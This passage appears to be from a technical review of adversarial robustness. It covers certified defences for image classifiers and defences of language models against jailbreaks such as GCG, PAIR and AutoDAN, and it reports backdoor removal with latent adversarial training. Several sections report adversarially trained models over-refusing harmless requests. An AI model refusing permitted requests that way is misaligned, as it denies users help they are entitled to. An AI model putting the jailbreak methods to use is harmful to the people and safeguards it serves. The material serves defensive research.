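On CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, starting with ℓ∞ attacks raised the final union accuracy more than adding the penalty did. Training from scratch was usually better still, but it takes far longer. On CIFAR-10, it took 61 hours, while initial training and three updates with the penalty took 27 hours in total.

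Noise penalties are a poor choice for fine-tuning. Dai and colleagues tested 144 pairs of a first and a second attack on ImageNette, starting from networks trained without a penalty, and measured union accuracy over the two attacks in each pair. The adversarial ℓ2 penalty raised union accuracy for most pairs, by up to 8.7 percentage points, while uniform noise lowered it for many.

The likely reason is the trade-off seen in the twelve-attack test, where noise penalties improved accuracy under some unfamiliar attacks but usually reduced it under the attack used in training. After fine-tuning, the network has trained on both attacks in a pair, so a noise penalty would usually lower accuracy on both, and the score includes no unfamiliar attack on which accuracy could improve. The adversarial penalties search the same perturbation sets as the training attacks, so they work toward the same goal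 as the rest of the loss. If a designer wants the noise penalty because it takes less computation, it makes sense to use it in the initial training, before anyone knows which attack will come next.

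## What can be guaranteed whatever attack is used?

A better attack might lower any of the robust accuracies in the tests so far. A certificate avoids this problem because it is a proof that no change within a stated distance of an image can alter the classifier's answer, even if the change comes from an attack not yet invented. The usual score is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier gets right and that have a certificate at a given distance.

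Two methods produce certificates for networks large enough to classify ImageNet. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. A Lipschitz-bounded network has weights that limit how much its output can change for a given change in input. Both methods mainly certify robustness to ℓ2 changes, and only to small ones.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certify an image as follows:

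1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to 100 copies of the image, classify each copy, and note the most common class.
2. Classify a much larger number of new noisy copies, such as 100,000, and count how many receive that class.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound p on the probability that a noisy copy receives the class. Choose the bound so that it is too high at most 0.1% of the time.
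4. If p is above one half, return the class and the certified radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, give no answer.

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If σ is 0.25 and 9,100 of 10,000 noisy copies receive the same class, the true probability of that class is at least 0.9, with 99.9% confidence. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.2816, so the radius is 0.25 × 1.2816 = 0.32, and no ℓ2 change shorter than this can alter the result of the vote.

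On CIFAR-10, this guarantee covers ℓ∞ changes of only about 1.5/255, because changing each of the 3,072 input values by that much gives an ℓ2 norm of 0.32.

The guarantee works because the noise is much larger than the attacker's change. With σ = 0.25, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a typical ℓ2 length of about 14. An attacker who moves the image by 0.32 moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by 0.32, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would suffer most from a move of length d, given only that it assigns the class to a share p of the original cloud. It has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the move, and its share after the move is

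Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ )

In the example, a move of 0.2 cuts the share from 0.90 to 0.68, and a move of 0.32 cuts it to 0.50, where the vote could go either way. No other classifier with the same starting share can fall further for the same move, so the proof doesn't depend on the network's architecture or weights.

Randomised smoothing acts when the network is in use, whereas a smoothness penalty changes the weights during training. Smoothing replaces the network's single answer with a vote, which limits how fast the result can change around every image, including images not used in training.

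The vote takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image. At that speed, certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take one graphics processor about 64 days, so they tested 500. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image, but the system gave no answer for 12% of images.

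An attacker can exploit these abstentions. A change just inside the certified radius can make the vote nearly tied, so the system may decline to answer. The certificate rules out a wrong answer caused by the change, but it doesn't guarantee an answer.

### Training the network for the vote

The proof holds for any base classifier, but the certificates are useful only if the network recognises noisy images, and training on clean images alone doesn't prepare it for that. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports results for smoothing with uniform noise, which certifies against ℓ1 changes. At an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 69.8% after training on noisy images and 10.2% after ordinary training, about the same as guessing.

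Training on attacks helps further. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) introduced a version of PGD that attacks the vote. At each step it averages the class probabilities over several noisy copies of the image and computes the loss of that average. An earlier attack averaged the losses of the separate copies instead and worked poorly. Salman and colleagues trained the network on noisy versions of the adversarial images that their attack produced.

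On ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 49% to 56%. Ordinary adversarial training of the base network gave noticeably lower certified accuracy, because it trains the network to classify single images correctly rather than to make the vote correct.

A designer can also place a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier, as Carlini and colleagues did in 2022 with a diffusion model that removes the noise in one step. The system resembles purifiers such as DiffPure, whose measured accuracy fell under stronger attacks. But the proof applies to the denoiser and classifier as one function, so a stronger attack can't lower the certified score.

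The denoiser makes mistakes, however, and the classifier then receives images unlike those it was trained on. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, search for the noise that makes the denoised image hardest to classify and train the classifier on the result. Their comparison on CIFAR-10 uses a 110-layer residual network throughout:

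| How the classifier was trained | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On random noise | 61.0% | 43.0% | 32.0% | 22.0% |
| On attacks against the vote | 74.9% | 63.4% | 51.9% | 39.6% |
| On clean images, with a denoiser | 61.4% | 45.2% | 30.6% | 23.0% |
| On denoised images | 69.6% | 57.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| On denoised images with the worst noise found | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |

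The second row comes from Salman and colleagues, whose June 2019 preprint gives a lower figure, 57%, at a radius of 0.5. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested their own method on only 500 images, so differences of two or three points between rows may be due to chance.

The best results at every radius therefore come from training that searches for harmful inputs, which is supervised. The San Diego group would have classed even training on random noise as supervised. But the certificate covers the same kind of change in every row, and the training affects only how many images the system can certify and at what radius.

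### Choosing the amount of noise

More noise allows a larger certified radius but hides more of the image. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10 in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, using a diffusion denoiser, an image transformer and 10,000 noisy copies per image.

| Noise σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
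| 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 28.6% | 11.2% |
| 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 19.3% | 10.3% |

The zeros in the first row come from the limited number of copies. Even if the classifier assigns all 10,000 to the same class, this proves only that the probability of that class is at least 0.9993, which gives a radius of 3.2σ, or 0.80. With 100,000 copies the limit is 3.8σ, so ten times the computation increases the largest possible radius by only about a fifth.

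Sun and colleagues let the noise vary between images. One smoothed network sets the noise level, and a second classifies the image with noise of that level. An attacker could change the level, so it needs its own certificate, and the final radius is the smaller of the certified radii for the level and the classification. The method took 22.6 seconds per image, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

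At most radii, the method did better than an earlier one with variable noise, but it doesn't remove the trade-off. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy was 60.6% at a radius of 0.5 and 17.0% at 2.0. At the same radii, a fixed σ of 0.5 gave 64.4% and 0%, and a fixed σ of 1.0 gave 47.8% and 24.0%. One of the fixed levels did better at every radius in the comparison, so the method is useful mainly to a designer who doesn't know which radius will matter.

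### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz-bounded network needs no vote, because the g/K bound applies to it directly. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the ℓ2 version for a top class that leads by g and a list of logits with Lipschitz constant L:

R = g / (√2 · L)

The factor √2 allows for one logit falling while another rises. If L is 1 and the top logit exceeds the next by 0.5, the radius is 0.35. The certificate uses logits the network already computes, so it takes a single forward pass and no random sampling.

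Ordinary networks also have Lipschitz constants, but multiplying the constants of their layers usually gives such a large bound that the guaranteed radius is too small to be useful. A large lead in such a network does not show that the prediction is robust. On one CIFAR-10 image, Brau and colleagues found that an ordinary 56-layer residual network had a lead of 10.2, which disappeared within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz-bounded network certified the same image to a distance of about 0.24.

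Designers usually give every layer a constant of 1, which the penalty in Parseval networks achieves only approximately. Many later networks instead build each weight matrix from a formula that can produce only suitable matrices. One such formula is

W = exp(θ − θᵀ)

where exp is the matrix exponential and training may change θ freely. For a layer with two inputs and two outputs, W is always a rotation, which never changes the distance between two points.

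*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids using such a formula on every pass through the network. It starts with matrices that preserve distances and multiplies each one by a very small rotation at every training step. A short series approximates this rotation well enough, but the small errors add up, so after each pass through the training data, it replaces every matrix with the nearest one that preserves distances exactly.

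LipNeXt also has to combine information from neighbouring pixels without stretching distances. Hu and colleagues prove that, for a single channel whose edges wrap around, the only convolution that preserves all distances is a shift, with or without a change of sign. Their network therefore shifts some channels by one pixel and then mixes the channels. It doesn't use attention, the main operation in transformers, because attention multiplies parts of the input together and its slope has no upper limit. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer that this approach has certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

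A small Lipschitz constant also makes a large lead harder to achieve. Training therefore has to reward leads of at least √2 · ε, where ε is the radius the designer wants to certify. For ε = 36/255, a common choice, the required lead is 0.2.

Training a Lipschitz-bounded network uses neither noise nor attacks, so these networks are the clearest case of an unsupervised defence with a guarantee. The designer still chooses the norm and the radius. For example, Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet networks for radii of 36/255 and 1, each with a training radius 1.5 times as large.

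Randomised smoothing also relies on a Lipschitz bound. Brau and colleagues point out that if p(x) is the exact share of noisy copies of x that receive a given class, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever the base network. With σ = 0.25, the constant is at most 4. In the earlier example, Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has to fall from 1.2816 to 0 before the vote can change, so the input has to move a distance of at least 1.2816/4 ≈ 0.32.

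### Cost and certified accuracy

Smoothing certifies many more images at large radii, but a Lipschitz-bounded network takes thousands of times less computation to use because it needs only one pass per image. In their comparisons, Hu and colleagues report the highest scores among Lipschitz-bounded networks at most radii. Hedayatnia and colleagues claimed new records for ℓ2 certificates in September 2025. The table compares their results.

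| Dataset | Method | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 0.14 | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 0.42 | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing | 75.2% | 0.5 | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing | 75.2% | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, trained for 0.14 | 57.0% | 0.14 | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, trained for 1.0 | 41.0% | 1.0 | 22.4% |
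| ImageNet | Smoothing | 79% | 0.5 | 74% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing | 79% | 1.0 | 64% |

On CIFAR-10, smoothing certifies more images at a radius of 0.5 than LipNeXt does at the easier radius of 0.42, but LipNeXt is far more accurate on clean images. LipNeXt is therefore the better choice on this dataset if the attacker can make only very small changes.

On ImageNet, smoothing is well ahead in both clean and certified accuracy. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 images, so the 64% could be off by about nine points by chance, which is too little to explain a gap of more than 40 points. Sun and colleagues report 52.4% at the same radius for an earlier system of the same kind.

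The gap probably exists because smoothing can use almost any pretrained classifier and denoiser, whereas a Lipschitz-bounded network must satisfy its constraint in every layer. LipNeXt needed two billion weights for the ImageNet results above, but it still improves on the previous Lipschitz-bounded network in the comparison, which certified 14.2% of images at a radius of 1. When Hu and colleagues made the network four times wider, certified accuracy on a 400-class subset of ImageNet rose from 22.9% to 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off.

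More training data also helps. LipNeXt's CIFAR-10 results used images from a diffusion model. According to Brau and colleagues, one study found that doubling the training set adds about five percentage points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. Progress this way will be slow, because each further gain needs twice as many images as the one before.

### Why ℓ∞ guarantees are so weak

An ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of at least 1.74 to guarantee robustness to the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 1.75, Salman and colleagues certified 24% of images and Cohen and colleagues 12%, far below the best adversarially trained network's 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. The smoothed classifiers' true ℓ∞ robustness may be much higher, because the ℓ∞ changes occupy only a small part of the ℓ2 ball that the certificate must cover.

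The gap between the two norms grows with image size. For an ImageNet image, which has 150,528 values, an ℓ2 radius of 1 guarantees robustness only to ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.66/255. Covering the usual ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 would require an ℓ2 radius of about 6.1. Certifying that radius with 100,000 noisy copies would require a σ of at least 1.6, even if the classifier gave every copy the same class, and certified accuracy is already low when σ is 1.

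Cohen and colleagues note that larger images can tolerate more noise, which partly answers this concern. Suppose a designer doubles the width and height of a picture without adding detail. Averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise, so the network can tolerate twice the σ, and the ℓ2 radius doubles. But a change of a given ℓ∞ size now has twice the ℓ2 length as well. The ℓ∞ guarantee therefore stays the same at best, and it shrinks if the designer can't raise the noise in proportion to the picture's width and height.

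With Gaussian noise, no proof can extend the guarantee beyond radius R unless it uses more information about the base classifier than its class probabilities. Cohen and colleagues showed that for any change longer than R, some classifier with the same class probabilities would give a different answer. The guaranteed set is therefore exactly an ℓ2 ball of radius R.

### What a certificate leaves out

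Within its radius, a certificate covers every attack algorithm, including adaptive attacks and those that use no gradients. It also covers small enough changes in other norms. For example, an ℓ2 certificate with radius 0.5 holds for every ℓ1 change of up to 0.5. An attack can be new in four ways, and a certificate fully removes only the risk from a new algorithm.

Many harmless-looking changes are far outside the certified radius. On CIFAR-10, moving a vertical black-white edge sideways by one pixel changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of 9.8, and raising the red value of every pixel by 0.05 changes it by 1.6. On ImageNet, brightening the whole image by 1/255 changes it by 1.5, more than the radius of 1 used in many comparisons. A certified classifier may well handle all these changes correctly, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that it will.

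A certificate also guarantees only that the network's answer stays the same, not that it is right. If the network labels a clean picture of a dog as a cat, the certificate may guarantee that every nearby picture gets the label "cat" too. Certified accuracy counts such an image as an error, but a system in use has no correct label to check against.

The program that computes a certificate can also contain mistakes. Brau and colleagues describe a study by Tobler and colleagues, who found exploitable flaws in the published code for one type of Lipschitz-bounded network. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test digits at a distance of 1.58, although attacks found many adversarial examples within that distance. A common way of estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so a program that stops the calculation early underestimates the constant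 and reports a radius that is too large.

### Other norms and movements of the image

Different types of noise give guarantees against different sets of changes. Laplace noise and uniform noise both give ℓ1 certificates. Uniform noise did better in the CIFAR-10 comparison in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, with a certified accuracy of 59.4% at an ℓ1 radius of 1 and 29.2% at a radius of 3. These radii are also well below the usual ℓ1 budget in attack tests, which is 12. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that researchers have extended smoothing to certify regions of other shapes.

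The Lipschitz argument also works for measures of distance other than pixel norms, provided the designer can bound how much each layer amplifies a change under the chosen measure. Brau and colleagues cite a text classifier whose certificate is stated as the number of edits an attacker would have to make.

For movements by whole pixels, a designer can check every case. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give only 49 versions of an image. If a deterministic classifier assigns all 49 to the same class, no such shift can change the prediction. If each version also has an ℓ2 certificate of at least 0.3, the guarantee extends to any of these shifts followed by any ℓ2 change of up to 0.3. Within these limits, attacks that combine movement with noise, as Tramèr and Boneh's mixed attacks did, would also fail.

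A Lipschitz-bounded network needs 49 passes for this check. Randomised smoothing needs 49 full votes, and the chance that at least one certificate is wrong could rise from 0.1% to as much as 4.9% unless the designer makes each vote stricter. Rotations, lighting and colour can vary continuously, so a list of cases can't cover them. A proof would also have to limit how much the prediction can vary between the cases checked.

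## Do the same differences appear in language models?

Many of the same differences appear in language models. A model trained on one kind of attack prompt can resist that attack but fail against others, and defences trained without attack prompts protect unevenly. But text has no equivalent of a small pixel change, and the designer usually wants the model to refuse harmful requests rather than keep a label constant. A model can therefore seem robust just because it refuses too many requests.

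### What changes when the input is text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. An attacker who can only type has to add or replace whole tokens, so they can't take PGD's small steps along the gradient and have to search a vast number of token combinations instead.

No norm measures whether two texts mean the same thing. Changing "safe" to "unsafe" reverses the meaning of a sentence with a single word, while a translation keeps the meaning even though every word is different. *MixAT* (2025) describes three perturbation sets for text, only one of which uses a norm. That set contains all changes to a request's embeddings up to a given size. The other two contain all rephrasings of the request and all strings of tokens that an attacker could append to it.

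Most recent work is about jailbreaks, prompts that lead a model to give an answer its developers trained it to refuse. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) explain that an image classifier should give the same label when its input changes slightly, whereas a chat model should avoid harmful output whatever the prompt. A jailbreak therefore doesn't have to resemble any original request.

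The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack gets a harmful answer. A model that refuses everything scores zero but is useless, like the image network that classified every picture as a ship, so testers also need to count how many harmless requests the model refuses.

### Training on attack prompts

R2D2, a method that Mazeika and colleagues proposed in 2024, is the closest counterpart to adversarial training on images. It generates new attack prompts against the current model during training, using GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string of tokens to a request. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, write the training loss as

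−log p(y | x, s) + log p(ŷ | x, s) − log p(y′ | x′)

where x is a harmful request, s the appended string, y a refusal and ŷ the harmful answer. The last term uses an ordinary request x′ and a helpful answer y′. Mazeika and colleagues found that without it the model could end up refusing every prompt.

In tests by Xhonneux and colleagues, R2D2 stopped GCG completely. Against PAIR, an attack that uses another language model to reword the request, it failed on 60% of harmful requests according to their results table, or 40% according to their text. Image networks show the same pattern when they are trained on perturbations bounded in one norm and attacked with perturbations bounded in another.

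Protection does seem to extend to longer strings of the same kind. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 result that training on appended strings of one length protects against strings whose length grows with the square of the training length. Of the four degrees of novelty, the longer strings represent a larger budget, not a new perturbation set.

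More recent evidence is more encouraging about new kinds of prompt. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) presents a defence that learns which of a model's attention heads to adjust and by how much. Attention heads are the components that combine information from different tokens. The experiment varied the harmful examples used in training:

| Harmful training examples | Attacks rejected | Benign requests accepted | Over-refusal rate |
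|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests, no jailbreaks | 96.44% | 98.52% | 10.32% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 98.32% | 97.00% | 11.12% |
| GCG prompts | 97.18% | 97.96% | 11.44% |
| All three | 96.58% | 97.68% | 10.08% |

Training on plain harmful requests worked about as well as training on all three kinds, whereas image networks usually need the relevant attacks, or similar ones, in their training data. One possible reason is that jailbreaks all aim to make the model produce harmful content, so a defence that detects this could work against many kinds of wording.

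The rejection rates are averages, though, and an attacker can choose whichever attack works best. In image tests, models with high average accuracy often had a union accuracy close to zero. The over-refusal rate of about 10% also suggests that part of the protection comes from refusing too readily.

### Adversarial training on embeddings

Generating attack prompts during training takes a lot of computation. Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,570 passes through the model for each R2D2 example. They avoid searching for prompts by changing the embeddings directly, which allows small gradient steps like those of PGD. They limit the ℓ2 distance each token's embedding can move, and for their 7-billion-weight models the limit was between 5% and 7.5% of the average size of an embedding.

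Continuous adversarial training (CAT) takes ten steps to find changes to the embeddings that make the harmful answer more likely. It then updates the weights with the same three-part loss as R2D2, but uses the altered embeddings instead of an appended string. Each example needs 20 passes. A weight update took 3.2 seconds, compared with 1,568 seconds for R2D2.

A variant called CAPO compares the trained model's probabilities with the original model's, so it needs no ordinary conversations in training. The table gives attack success rates on 40 harmful requests that were not in the training data. CAT and CAPO trained on none of the three attacks, while R2D2 trained on GCG. AutoDAN is another automated method for writing jailbreaks.

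| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Original | 87.5% | 65.0% | 90.0% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 17.5% | 0.0% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Phi-3-Mini | Original | 25.0% | 12.5% | 40.0% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAT | 5.0% | 2.5% | 40.0% | 65.0% |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAPO | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 75.0% | 60.0% | 87.5% | 100% |
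| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 5.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 99% |
| Zephyr-7B | R2D2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.0% | 42.5% |

The paper's own table labels the second Zephyr row CAPO, but its text and training settings indicate CAT.

Robustness to changes in embeddings carries over to typed attacks, but how much depends on the model. CAT reduced PAIR's success rate by 77.5 percentage points on Zephyr, by 12.5 on Mistral and not at all on Phi-3-Mini. The test used only 40 requests, so differences of a few points mean little, but these gaps are too large to be due to chance alone.

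The attacks on embeddings account for the gain. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained the small model Gemma with CAPO's loss but no attacks, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points, compared with 52.5 points for full CAPO. A version with a single attack step reduced GCG's success rate by 62.5 points. But GCG was the only attack tested, so this result doesn't rule out the overfitting that one-step training can cause in image networks.

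Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. The p-value of 0.0075 implies that they compared only four models, all versions of Gemma. The result only weakly supports using embedding attacks as a general substitute for tests with typed prompts.

Such small changes to an embedding rarely turn one token into another, so it isn't obvious why training on them helps against typed attacks. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a partial explanation. For a transformer much simpler than the ones people use, it derives an upper bound on the error under typed attacks, and this bound falls as the embedding changes used in training get larger. The proof doesn't predict which jailbreaks will still succeed.

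### Refusals and the style of a request

R2D2 answered only 42.5% of the harmless requests because it had partly learned to refuse a style of writing. The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands, such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions". The trained model refused the request "Tell me a story" but accepted it when the user asked politely. It had learned a shortcut, as image networks did when they learned to read the correct label from the FGSM pattern.

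Standard tests of usefulness did not detect the problem. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, R2D2 scored 61.7%, slightly above the original Zephyr's 60.3%. Testers normally run MMLU without the chat format that surrounds a user's message in real use, and R2D2 refuses far more often with that format than without it. When Xhonneux and colleagues added the format, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 questions, the CAT version of Zephyr refused 217, and the original Zephyr refused none.

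CAT also reduces the quality of answers. On MT-Bench, which grades conversations out of ten, Mistral's score fell from 6.74 to 5.81 and Zephyr's from 7.28 to 5.51. Image networks similarly lose clean accuracy, but that loss is easier to notice than a tendency to refuse harmless commands.

### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) alters the model's internal activations instead of its input. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, proposed it for failures that the designer can't describe in advance. If f is the part of the model before a chosen layer and g the part after it, the objective is

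min over weights of Σᵢ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss( g(f(xᵢ) + δ), yᵢ ) ]

This method keeps the min-max objective but perturbs the network's activations instead of its input. Casper and colleagues reasoned that later layers represent concepts more abstractly, so one change there may correspond to many different inputs. However, the perturbation budget is harder to choose, because nobody knows what an activation change of a given size means.

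Casper and colleagues got their strongest results on images. They trained a 50-layer residual network and tested it on 18 attacks from Kaufmann and colleagues' benchmark. They measured the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy by the area under a curve, and LAT improved it 68% more than adversarial training on pixels did. Training on pixels made most saved versions of the network less robust to these attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues had found the opposite, but Casper and colleagues fine-tuned for only one pass through the data.

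The gains on text were small. Casper and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise descriptions of injuries and tested it on adversarial examples written by people. LAT outperformed embedding training by 1.1% on the same kind of measure.

They also tested backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger phrase activates, but not jailbreaks. LAT removed backdoors from a text generator more effectively than embedding training did on one dataset, but less effectively on another. Every kind of training made a backdoor stronger in some runs.

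Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, did test them, with a targeted version of LAT. For each harmful request, it searches for a change δ to the activations h that lowers

−log p(r | h + δ) − log( 1 − p(c | h + δ) )

where r is a harmful answer and c a refusal. The model then trains on the same loss with r and c exchanged, plus a term that keeps its behaviour on harmless requests close to the original. The designer needs examples of harmful answers but no jailbreak prompts. In tests with the untargeted version, results were similar under some attacks and much worse under others, so knowing what a failure looks like does help.

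The next table shows attack success rates for Llama-3-8B. Refusal training uses harmful requests without perturbations. The method in the last row perturbs both embeddings and activations, so its result doesn't show how much LAT contributes by itself.

| Training | Direct requests | PAIR | GCG | Most successful of six attacks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.6% | 8.9% | 19.7% | 48.8% | 63.8% |
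| Refusal training | 0.0% | 14.3% | 3.9% | 14.3% | 63.9% |
| With embedding and activation changes | 0.0% | 3.3% | 0.9% | 6.8% | 61.3% |

Refusal training alone made the model more vulnerable to PAIR, though it helped against the other attacks. Adding perturbations corrected this but lowered the model's MMLU score by 2.6 points. Sheshadri and colleagues also wrote harmless requests in the style of the harmful ones, and the model still answered 99.8% of them, so it avoided R2D2's main fault. On the older Llama-2-7B, their method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the model.

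They also applied LAT to five models with backdoors, without using the triggers in training. A scoring model rated one model's answers to prompts containing the trigger at −6.95 on average, where higher scores mean safer answers. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to −1.27 and LAT raised it to 2.78. This is good evidence that perturbing activations can protect against an input that the designer doesn't know, although the designer still needs a rough idea of the harmful behaviour to remove.

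CAT and LAT can count as supervised or unsupervised, depending on what "attack" means. Both search for harmful perturbations at every step, so they are supervised defences against changes to embeddings or activations. But a real user can't make such changes, and the training data contains no typed jailbreaks, so against those the methods are unsupervised. Perceptual adversarial training on images is similarly mixed.

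### Voting over altered prompts

SmoothLLM adapts randomised smoothing to text and requires no training. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, describe these steps:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and change a random q% of the characters in each.
2. Collect the model's answer to each copy and judge whether it is harmful.
3. If more than half the answers are harmful, return one of them. Otherwise, return a harmless one.

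Robey and colleagues designed the method after finding that the strings GCG appends to prompts stop working when a few characters change. Against the open model Vicuna, GCG succeeded 98% of the time without the defence and less than 1% with it. Using only two copies of the prompt, with 10% of characters replaced, still reduced the rate to 13.9%.

The defence was much less effective against PAIR, whose prompts still make sense with a few spelling mistakes. It cut PAIR's success rate by about half on Vicuna and GPT-4, but by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. Spelling mistakes also make ordinary questions harder. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

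SmoothLLM's guarantee is weaker than an image certificate. It assumes that an appended string always fails once at least k of its characters change, and nobody can prove this for a real model. Under that assumption, one can calculate α, the probability that an altered copy gets a harmless answer. The probability that the vote returns a harmless answer is then

Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

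where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and α = 0.8, the result is 99.4%. With α = 0.3, it is only 15%, so the vote is less safe than answering a single altered copy. Voting makes the more common outcome more likely, and for a well-worded jailbreak that may be the harmful one.

Later work tries to correct both weaknesses. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) proposes a probabilistic certificate for SmoothLLM. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) argues for alterations that preserve a prompt's meaning, such as paraphrases, instead of random character changes. But *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) points out that most smoothing defences of this kind need a second language model to paraphrase prompts or judge answers. The second model adds computation and may need defending too.

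A simpler unsupervised defence rejects prompts with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns very low probability. In Robey and colleagues' comparison, such a filter stopped GCG almost completely but reduced PAIR's success rate by only 32%, while SmoothLLM reduced it by 60%. The filter detects unreadable text, which GCG produces but other jailbreaks can work without.

### Ordinary requests that training missed

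Hu and colleagues argue that adversarially trained models also fail on requests written without any optimisation, such as a harmful question translated into another language or put in the past tense. Training makes the model robust around each prompt in a small dataset, but many natural ways of asking lie far from all of those prompts. Image networks have blind spots for the same reason, although an attacker can probably reach one more easily by rewording a question than by altering a photograph.

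Their remedy, distributional adversarial training (DAT), generates more prompts before applying CAT. They use a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text at any position, so it can start from a harmful answer and generate prompts that might have led to that answer. Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful request in their training set, kept the 16 that worked best against the model, and trained on the resulting 1,600 prompts.

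They support this with a proof. Suppose the loss under attack never exceeds M, and the generator's prompts for a given answer differ from real ones by at most ε on average, measured by total variation. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of prompts. The average loss on generated prompts is then within 2Mε of the average loss on real ones, so with M = 1 and ε = 0.1, the gap is at most 0.2. But keeping only the most effective prompts changes their distribution, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to the method as they used it.

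Hu and colleagues report that DAT made models considerably more robust than CAT, LAT and MixAT, which adds typed attacks to embedding training. If so, the 2024 results no longer represent the best available defences. But one of their test attacks generates prompts the same way as DAT's training, so success against it is not evidence of robustness to unseen attacks.

### Missing tests and comparisons

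A bigger concern is how researchers test these defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks get past jailbreak defences, and criticises the common practice of testing on a fixed set of known prompts. It considers testing worse than it was for image classifiers a decade earlier. It also recommends including human attackers, who regularly find jailbreaks that automated searches miss. Robey and colleagues tried an adaptive version of GCG against SmoothLLM and found it no stronger than the ordinary one. However, they optimised it against an approximation of SmoothLLM, and early image defences passed similar tests but later failed.

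The studies also differ in their models, harmful requests and methods of judging answers, so their success rates can't be ranked against one another. Hu and colleagues tested CAT, LAT, MixAT and DAT under the same attacks, but their listed defences include neither SmoothLLM nor a smoothness penalty without an attack search. A fair test of the supervised and unsupervised approaches would apply both to the same model, match them on how many harmless requests they refuse, and let the attacker adapt to each. It would also need larger models, since those in these studies of CAT, LAT and DAT had at most about 14 billion weights.
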